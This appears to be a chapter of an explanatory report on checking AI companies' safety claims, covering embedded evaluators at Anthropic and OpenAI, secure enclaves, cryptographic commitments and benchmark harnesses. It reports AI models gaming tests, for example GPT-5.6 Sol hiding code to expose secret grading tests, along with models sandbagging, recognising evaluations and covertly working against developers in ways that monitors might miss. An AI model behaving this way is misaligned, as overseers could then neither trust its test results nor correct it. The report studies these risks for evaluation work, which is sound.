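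The publication terms were much tighter. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted. The evaluators said they expected more openness in future.

A reader of that summary cannot easily tell how much the cuts matter. METR had already used a simple remedy in its report on four companies' internal models earlier in the year. It stated that, except where the text said otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions. Such a statement reveals no secrets. The reader must still rely on METR's judgement of what was important, but METR had seen the missing passages.

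Charnock and colleagues want terms like these settled in advance. Under their proposal, evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk work, and a company that refused a request would tell them why. Evaluators would work inside the company continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. They would keep editorial control, and the company could redact only narrow kinds of sensitive information. Serious concerns that the company left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body, and later perhaps to a government.

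The pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI are reasonable evidence that this is feasible. They are weaker evidence about whether an evaluator would catch a company that was trying to hide something, since both companies invited the evaluators in and chose what they would look at. Evaluators who stay continuously may also come to share the views of the people they assess after years in the same office.

### Six METR staff at Anthropic

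On 15 October Anthropic announced the fullest arrangement so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Amodei had promised an ongoing arrangement, so this goes well beyond METR's earlier access in both duration and information.

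Anthropic says it cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require only narrowly defined kinds of redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. If these terms hold, Anthropic no longer has the veto it had over METR's earlier reviews.

Reuters' longer account says that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture (the way its designers built it) are off limits, while UA.News and CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* say METR may have to leave these out of its reports. The difference matters because an evaluator can tell readers whether unpublished information changed her mind only if she has seen it. The architecture also bears directly on safety. If METR's staff can't look at it, they may still have to take Anthropic's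 word, as they did with the assurance checklist, that the model doesn't do large amounts of hidden computation.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first make narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. The third tier has similar publication rights and much more access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic has announced this review but can still block its publication. Anthropic described its partnerships other than METR's, including the one with Accenture's Faculty, as being at an early stage.

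The terms were not easy to reach. A few days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access.

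Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice, whereas six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He is right that six people can't examine everything, but they can examine a random sample, or whatever worries them most, as long as they make that choice themselves. A bigger problem with the comparison is that Anthropic chose METR, whereas a bank does not choose its examiners.

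### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own task. It presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House accord. NPR reported that six companies pledged in the accord to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi quote the terms at length.

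| Assessor | What it examines | Models | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, behaviour the monitors flagged |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Checkpoints from that run | Transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
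| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected public and unreleased models | The tests, their results, related safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models | "Deep access" to internal systems, which OpenAI describes less precisely |

Apollo has a team of six for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with another eight planned for early 2027. Both have far longer than the July investigators had.

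METR's assessment examines one chosen training run in depth. METR can set its own priorities within that run and search for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed. It may therefore be able to vouch for what happened in that run, but its findings won't cover the rest of OpenAI's training. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, though not yet on its scope.

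According to thezvi, Transluce will not be able to share results about internal-only models with the public, and those are the models that readers can least check for themselves. Goodfire hardly vouches for results under these terms, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares its role to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

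### An engineer's remark

Apollo has published an unusual rule about what it hears from OpenAI employees. It can publish information based on those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions to an Apollo researcher that one of the monitors was off for three weeks in June. Apollo can ask OpenAI for an attestation and, if it gets one, publish the fact and cite OpenAI as the source. It can also look for the gap in the monitoring records and, if it finds one, publish that as its own finding. If OpenAI declines and the records don't show the gap, the engineer's remark stays private. Apollo can then report that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

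The rule has some merit, because engineers misremember and pass on rumours. Even without the rule, Apollo would want to see the records before vouching for such a claim. It can still use remarks it can't publish to decide where to look.

But readers learn very little from a refusal. OpenAI would refuse if the engineer was mistaken, because it could not honestly attest to something false. It might also refuse if he was right and the fact was embarrassing. Readers can't tell which is the case. They at least learn that something is missing, which readers of the summer pilot's summary could not count on. It would help if OpenAI had to say whether it was refusing because the claim was false, because it didn't know, or because the answer was confidential.

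Apollo's redaction terms with OpenAI are better, and fairly close to METR's with Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not ask for cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

### Approved contacts and no Slack

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's programme concerned access to employees rather than models. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation gets substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors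 seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She asked readers to imagine being an "employee" on those terms.

These restrictions make the attestation rule more limiting. If the only written record of the engineer's broken monitor is a Slack thread, Apollo can't independently establish that the monitor was broken, and OpenAI decides whether anyone outside hears of it. An engineer who is not on the approved list can't raise the problem quietly.

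He may also have reason to be careful. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with the Hugging Face report. The stated reason was some kind of improper information sharing in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but points out that either way they could discourage others from talking to assessors. All three researchers have criticised the new terms, saying they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He said "Nobody had a good answer" when he asked colleagues why this was necessary, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access.

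The main facts the critics complain about don't depend on their word, because Apollo's published terms include the approved contacts and the attestation rule. The critics may not be impartial. People a company has just dismissed may well be hostile to it, and Mother Jones, which published one of the harshest articles, belongs to an organisation that has sued OpenAI. Mother Jones also reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and often approves the members of assessors' teams.

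OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, and have a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

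That is probably true, and an assessor with checkpoints and training records can find out a great deal without Slack. The process for adding contacts is a weaker answer, because OpenAI learns from a request to speak to a particular engineer that he may have something to say. thezvi also noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although that was the main purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators when he proposed them. He was still glad the assessments were happening, because nobody had forced OpenAI to hold them, and he thought all four organisations were good choices.

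### Four claims, tested separately

Apollo's assessment has the most explicit design of the four. Companies increasingly defend their models with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo breaks the case against covert sabotage into claims and tests each one. At OpenAI there are four:

1. Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
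2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion do not produce it.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while the company used them internally.
4. If a model did reason its way to subversion, the company could detect that reasoning.

An evaluator with black-box access could test the second claim, and to some extent the fourth if she could also read the chain of thought. She would need training data and the rules for rewards to test the first, and months of internal company records to test the third. Apollo Research argued in September that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like the one at Hugging Face, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

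The claims also depend on one another, and the third gives a reader little assurance until somebody has tested the fourth. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and then learns that the monitors flagged no attempts. If the monitors would have flagged an attempt 90% of the time, a model that made none is ten times as likely to go unflagged as one that made an attempt, so the reader's confidence in the third claim should rise from 50% to 91%. If the monitors would have flagged an attempt only 20% of the time, the reader's confidence should rise to just 56%.

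The second claim has a similar weakness. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that more capable models are likely to get better at hiding that they have recognised a test. A model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested will pass, and its chain of thought may not reveal that it knew. An assessor who can examine earlier checkpoints and training rewards has other evidence.

Splitting up the argument this way should make the results more useful than a single verdict on whether the model is safe. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims, and each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. A reader could then learn that, say, the first two claims held up, the third held for the records Apollo saw, and the fourth remains open. Apollo also argues that a third party can examine details too sensitive to publish and report only the conclusion.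 Detecting this kind of deception takes specialised skills, which an outside group could develop by working with several companies if such assessments become routine.

The method's weak point is its list of claims, because someone who tests four claims carefully may never find a problem that none of them covers. The July investigators also had set questions, and readers complained most about the ones that were left out. METR's broader proposal, which OpenAI cut down to a single training run, was meant to search for problems outside such a list. The two approaches would work well together, since Apollo could test what the company says about its models while METR looked for problems that nobody had thought to make a claim about.

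It is too early to compare their results. On 23 November METR's list of publications had no report labelled as coming from the new Anthropic programme. METR had reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it describes both as external reviews. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* also lists a risk assessment exercise that ran from August to October. The work at OpenAI had barely begun. If Apollo started as soon as OpenAI announced the programme, its four months will end in March 2027.

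## Can mathematics or secure hardware take the witness's place?

An evaluator inside an AI company may see a great deal, but readers still have to take her word for it. Readers can check some other kinds of results themselves. If someone claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97, a reader can confirm it by multiplying the two numbers, without knowing how the person found them or whether he is honest. Few test results are this easy to check, but mathematicians and engineers can make some of them easier.

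### Proofs a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 families of related results, and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. Outsiders can check the proofs even though they can't use the model.

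Checking them by hand would take years, since many are over 100 pages long. OpenAI therefore also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program checks that each one follows from the rules of logic. Authors write "sorry" in place of any step they haven't proved. Quartz (2026) reported that ten earlier OpenAI proofs, released in August, contained no "sorry".

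Even a complete Lean proof may prove the wrong thing. Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it into Lean left out "greater than 2", a model could correctly disprove the faulty version, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 problems into Lean for a mathematics test and warned that the translations might contain errors. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that OpenAI's Lean statements matched the original problems.

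A model can also cheat, for instance by adding what it was supposed to prove as an assumption. In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) warns newcomers to Lean not to trust an AI's proof just because the program accepts it. The blogger recommends keeping the theorem statements in separate files and using other software to confirm that the proofs establish exactly those statements. People then only have to read the statements and definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proofs.

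Most of OpenAI's manuscripts had no such check. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that 300 of the 719, or 42%, had their main result in Lean. The share is lower when counted by problem, at 127 of 372, or 34%, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that within a day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because one of them contained a sign error, a kind of mistake Lean is good at catching, and revised 14 others.

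### Who found it?

A correct proof doesn't show who found it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company said its model found the solution in 88 hours, and that translating and checking it took another 17. But two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, according to 24 Kanal's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026). OpenAI denied it. The proof could be correct whichever side is right, so settling the dispute would require the mathematicians' dated drafts and a record of what the model had seen, which OpenAI holds.

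Outsiders can correct a false claim of discovery more easily when the real source is public. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website listing the problems, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

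How much help a model had also matters to anyone judging what it can do. An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of OpenAI's October proofs.

### Why a success rate is different

If the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, its success rate was about 9%. OpenAI claims full solutions to only 63% of the 372, which would make the rate about 6%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 372 with a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement. Readers can't tell whether the later problems were harder, because OpenAI hasn't published the ones its model failed to solve. Leaving 2,000 failures out of the count would have doubled the rate without making any published proof less sound. Willison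 (2026) noticed a similar omission in August, when OpenAI said that each of its ten proofs had cost less than $2,000 but not how often it had spent that much without getting a proof.

Claims about safety are even harder to check this way. The company whose model solved 30 of 100 hazardous tasks could show an auditor the 30 solutions. If the model produced them, they prove that it can solve at least 30. But the company needs to show that the model can't solve 50, and the 70 failures don't prove that, because a model can give a wrong answer on purpose. Similarly, no single document can prove that a model never tried to deceive its developers.

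So to check a reported rate or a claim that something never happened, an outsider needs evidence about the test itself, starting with which model was tested and under which rules.

### A fingerprint published in advance

Robert Hooke, who had kept Boyle's air pump working, wanted to prove that he had discovered a law without telling his rivals what it was. In 1676 he published the letters of a Latin sentence in alphabetical order. Two years later he published the sentence, which meant that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, and anyone could check that the letters matched.

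A cryptographic commitment is a more secure version of Hooke's trick. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint.

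Before an evaluation, a company could publish fingerprints of the model's weights, the tasks, the harness and the grading rules. Afterwards it would show the files to an auditor, who would recompute the fingerprints. If the company had switched to an easier grading rule, the fingerprints wouldn't match. The company should add a long random number to any short file before fingerprinting it. Otherwise an outsider who suspected that the file gave a pass mark could fingerprint every mark from 0 to 100 and see which one matched.

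Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, explain that a company might submit one version of a model for safety testing and sell another, because the version that does best in the test may not be the one customers find most useful. They suggest giving each version an identifier that reveals nothing about the model. A fingerprint would be better than a number the company assigns, because the company could give two different models the same number.

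A commitment would also have helped METR when OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for dangerous biological ability. If OpenAI had published a fingerprint of the file containing those thresholds before the tests and shown METR the file afterwards, METR could have vouched that the thresholds predated the tests.

But a company could publish five fingerprints for five different pass marks and later reveal only the convenient one. Readers should therefore expect it to reveal the contents of every commitment it makes about a test. It could also try the test in private before committing to anything. And it could commit to one model and run another, because a fingerprint proves only that the company had a particular file.

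### A test inside a sealed machine

Protected hardware can provide evidence of what a machine actually ran. A secure enclave is a protected environment in which the chip encrypts everything held in memory, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a company and an evaluator can use one when each has something to hide from the other. In outline, it works like this:

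1. One side rents a machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. It can switch the machine off but has no other special powers.
2. The machine takes a fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, and the chip signs the fingerprints with a secret key that depends on numbers the manufacturer built in. This is hardware attestation. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Each also supplies a new random number for the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old one.
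3. The company sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test prompts, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
4. Both sides approve the code, and the model answers the prompts inside the enclave.
5. The enclave releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as a total score, and then shuts down. This destroys the key to its memory.

The fingerprints in the second step are of little use unless somebody knows which software they belong to. Ideally the software is public, and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprints. Even one person who gets a different fingerprint can then expose a substitution. The software must also let nobody log in, because an administrator who did so after the chip had signed could change the program. The enclave's operating system therefore has no keyboard, screen or remote login.

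The company's code for running its model may itself be secret, and secret code could copy the evaluator's prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues propose letting the company black out parts of the code while a program checks that those parts use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that can't send data anywhere.

### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind announced the first such test of a proprietary model in August 2026, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The model had been open to the public since 2025, but anyone who wanted to test it had to send Google the questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare a model that has trained on the questions to a student who has seen the exam paper. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such training in about half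 of 31 models.

Two organisations ran tests. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts about hazards such as chemical weapons and self-harm. These prompts came from a reserve that MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the testers and Google DeepMind. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers.

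Trask and colleagues report no score, so the pilot gives no evidence about how safe the model is. But it showed that two organisations were willing to put real secrets into one machine. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and AISI had used only the old, public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues say that the extra computing was less than 5%, and that the legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle.

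Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in the protection. Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary components that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't have all of it inspected or checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild Google's version of the operating system and get the same fingerprint, because the process uses private keys. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation report.

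These gaps matter because an enclave is meant to protect its users unless the cloud provider and the chip maker collude against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and one of the two users. It could be confident that its model was safe in its own data centre. AVERI and the Singapore institute had to trust Google more than the design intends, although they still had better protection than a promise not to keep their prompts. The account of the pilot also comes from the organisations that took part.

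Larger models are also a problem. The pilot used a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that the most powerful models take up several terabytes and that current enclaves usually aren't practical for them. Two terabytes would fill 25 H100s, and the connections between the chips would also need protection.

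The proposal *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* is more optimistic and calls the protected hardware "production-ready". It aims to let an evaluator study a model's internal activity inside an enclave without being able to copy the weights. This could reveal an ability that the model hides in ordinary tests, but the software for this still has to be built and tested.

### Proof without the weights

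A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a chip. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, a woman has a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they are different colours. He puts them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she would be guessing, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million (1 in 2²⁰). After 20 right answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

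To prove what its model had answered, a company would first publish a commitment to the weights. It would then run the model on a prompt and publish the answer with a proof that the committed weights produce that answer. An outsider could check the proof without seeing the weights.

These proofs also depend on random checks. The company turns the model's calculation, a huge number of additions and multiplications, into polynomials, which are expressions like *x*³ + 2*x* + 5. Two polynomials should be equal if every step of the calculation is right, and will differ if any step is wrong. Two different polynomials whose highest power is *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a million and the checker picks one of 2⁶⁴ points at random, the chance that a false calculation passes is at most

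1,000,000 / 2⁶⁴

or about 1 in 18 trillion. The company also mixes in random numbers, so that the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights.

The difficulty is speed. FAR.AI reports that making such a proof has historically been many orders of magnitude slower than running the model, although researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. In 2024, zkLLM, a system from the University of Waterloo, could prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, proving 1,000 runs would take about ten days, and the largest models have trillions of weights. FAR.AI considers it increasingly plausible that proofs will keep up with a frontier model in the coming years.

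Zero-knowledge proofs also don't hide the test from the company. The company normally has to run the model and make the proof itself, so it sees the evaluator's prompts. An enclave is more useful when both the test and the model must stay secret.

It would take less computation to record the model's inputs and outputs and later have someone rerun a random sample, as the engineers in Gujarat did with the auditors' readings. But a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total because of rounding, which can change a language model's next word. Researchers at the workshop presented a prototype that handles these differences. Whoever reruns the sample still needs access to the model, so this method works best with an enclave or an evaluator the company already trusts.

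### What is left to trust

Anyone relying on an enclave has to trust the chip maker, because somebody could forge an attestation if a chip's secret numbers leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to certify its chips. Physical security matters too. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud provider couldn't read the data even by inspecting the memory, but *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. In October 2025 researchers published such an attack, called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD chips.

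Such an attack requires access to the machine, and an AI company running a test in its own data centre has that access. An evaluator would be safer with a machine in somebody else's building, or in a case that shows when someone has opened it. FAR.AI also suggests measuring a data centre's power use from outside, which gives only a rough idea of what the chips are doing but doesn't depend on their signatures.

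Even a perfect attestation covers only the model in the enclave. Customers would need separate evidence that the company gives them the same model. FAR.AI thinks current methods can prove which version is running, and notes that Anthropic has promised a prototype that would sign a model's outputs to show which weights produced them. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders get no signed outputs to check. A signature also can't show that the company doesn't have another, more dangerous model.

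Finally, an enclave will run a test correctly whether or not the test is any good. MLCommons warns that a good result on its benchmark doesn't mean a model is safe, only that the test found no critical weaknesses. It adds that its prompts are artificial and that results can vary considerably from a model's actual behaviour. Keeping the prompts secret makes the quality of the test harder to judge, because it hides them from independent critics as well as from the company. Readers of a double-blind score therefore have to trust that the evaluator asked the right questions.

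## Does a confirmed score show what the model can do?

Readers can get a wrong idea of what a model can do even when an auditor has confirmed that the company ran the test it described on the model it named and counted the answers correctly. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a non-profit that designs reasoning tests for AI, published two correct scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

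### What Astra could remember

The games belong to a test called ARC-AGI-3. Each is a puzzle without instructions, so the player has to try moves to learn the rules and what counts as winning. The score depends partly on how many moves the model needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations (compaction).

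OpenAI had complained about this in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the same test. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, Sol could also no longer see its oldest moves. When OpenAI turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

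Astra's 62.7% can be compared with the scores of other companies' models, because all the models play under the same plain conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future general AI should be able to win under those conditions. The 99.9% is evidence of what Astra can do with the kind of memory OpenAI gives its models in its own products, which is closer to what a customer or an attacker would use. Neither figure measures Astra by itself, since a model can't play without some harness.

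Many people instead compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol scored on the Standard harness. The news site TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it did too. This exaggerated the improvement, but the fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a very large one.

ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the Standard harness and never fell below 96.7% on the other harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), and ARC Prize doesn't explain why. An auditor could truthfully confirm any of these 12 scores. Even the highest is narrow evidence of what Astra can do, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra has general intelligence.

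### Eleven hours or 270

A score can also depend on what the tester counts as success. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, expresses a model's ability as a task length, measured by how long a human expert takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model should succeed half the time.

METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

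*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the human time, and *b* is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon, *h*, is the human time at which the chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for two hours, or that it has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third and never solved another third.

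In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests used to grade its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

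| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes 270 hours as nearly seven working weeks.

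METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, suits an employer who wants to know how often Sol will do a job as instructed. But it may understate Sol's skill, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates Sol's skill at the intended work, although a security team would want to know that Sol can break into a test. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

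The estimates are so far apart partly because METR has few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. At six attempts each, the far end of the curve depends on 30 runs, so reclassifying a few of them can move the horizon a lot. METR considers all measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and it didn't treat any of its three figures for Sol as robust.

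Automatic marking also limits which abilities a test can measure. Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks have clear criteria that a program can check. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. A long time horizon in software therefore doesn't show that a model can decide what is worth building.

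### What a failure proves

One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but a failure may only reflect the harness or a half-hearted test.

Repeating the test gives only limited assurance. Suppose a model fails a hazardous task 100 times in a row. A model with a true success rate of 3% would do this about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), so the tester can be fairly confident that the rate is below 3%, but only for that harness and budget. The rate could still be 2%, and someone who made 1,000 attempts would then expect 20 successes.

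OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. If each attempt costs $50 and one in 50 works, a success costs $2,500 on average, which many criminals could afford.

OpenAI's guidance recommends different tests for different claims. To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and choose the harnesses in advance. To find out what a model can do, they should use the strongest setup a capable user could reasonably put together. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack the expected attacker could manage. If the score is still improving when the budget runs out, they should report it as a lower bound. In AISI's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%.

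OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying that low scores come from poor harnesses. But there is a reason to take its advice about harnesses seriously: in a test of dangerous abilities, following it tends to produce higher scores, which OpenAI would presumably rather not see.

An auditor needs fairly little evidence to vouch that a model *can* do a task. She has to see a complete record of one success and check that this model produced it without cheating or finding the answer online. To vouch that a model *cannot* do the task, she has to rule out every other explanation for its failures. She needs a version without safeguards, the developer's advice on the best harness, a large budget, and the raw chain of thought, which may show whether the model was stuck or holding back. Ideally, she could also fine-tune the model, in case a little training would bring out the missing skill.

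METR had several of these things for Sol, and it concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had failed, so it based that conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but part of the evidence for it came from the company that made Sol.

A claim that a model can't do a dangerous task is most believable when the model fails by a wide margin. If it fails at much easier versions of the task, even with a good harness and a large budget, small improvements in elicitation are unlikely to make it dangerous. If it fails narrowly, the person vouching should say only that the methods she tried didn't work.

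### Models that recognise a test

All this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Some models can detect when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. A model might hide a skill or behave better than usual.

Apollo Research gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its skill. The model understood that high scores might lead OpenAI to delay its release or train away its knowledge. It still scored 100% on both versions of a question-and-answer test. But according to OpenAI's guidance, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% in a control condition. GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to underperform, or it may have answered correctly because it guessed that the testers were looking for underperformance.

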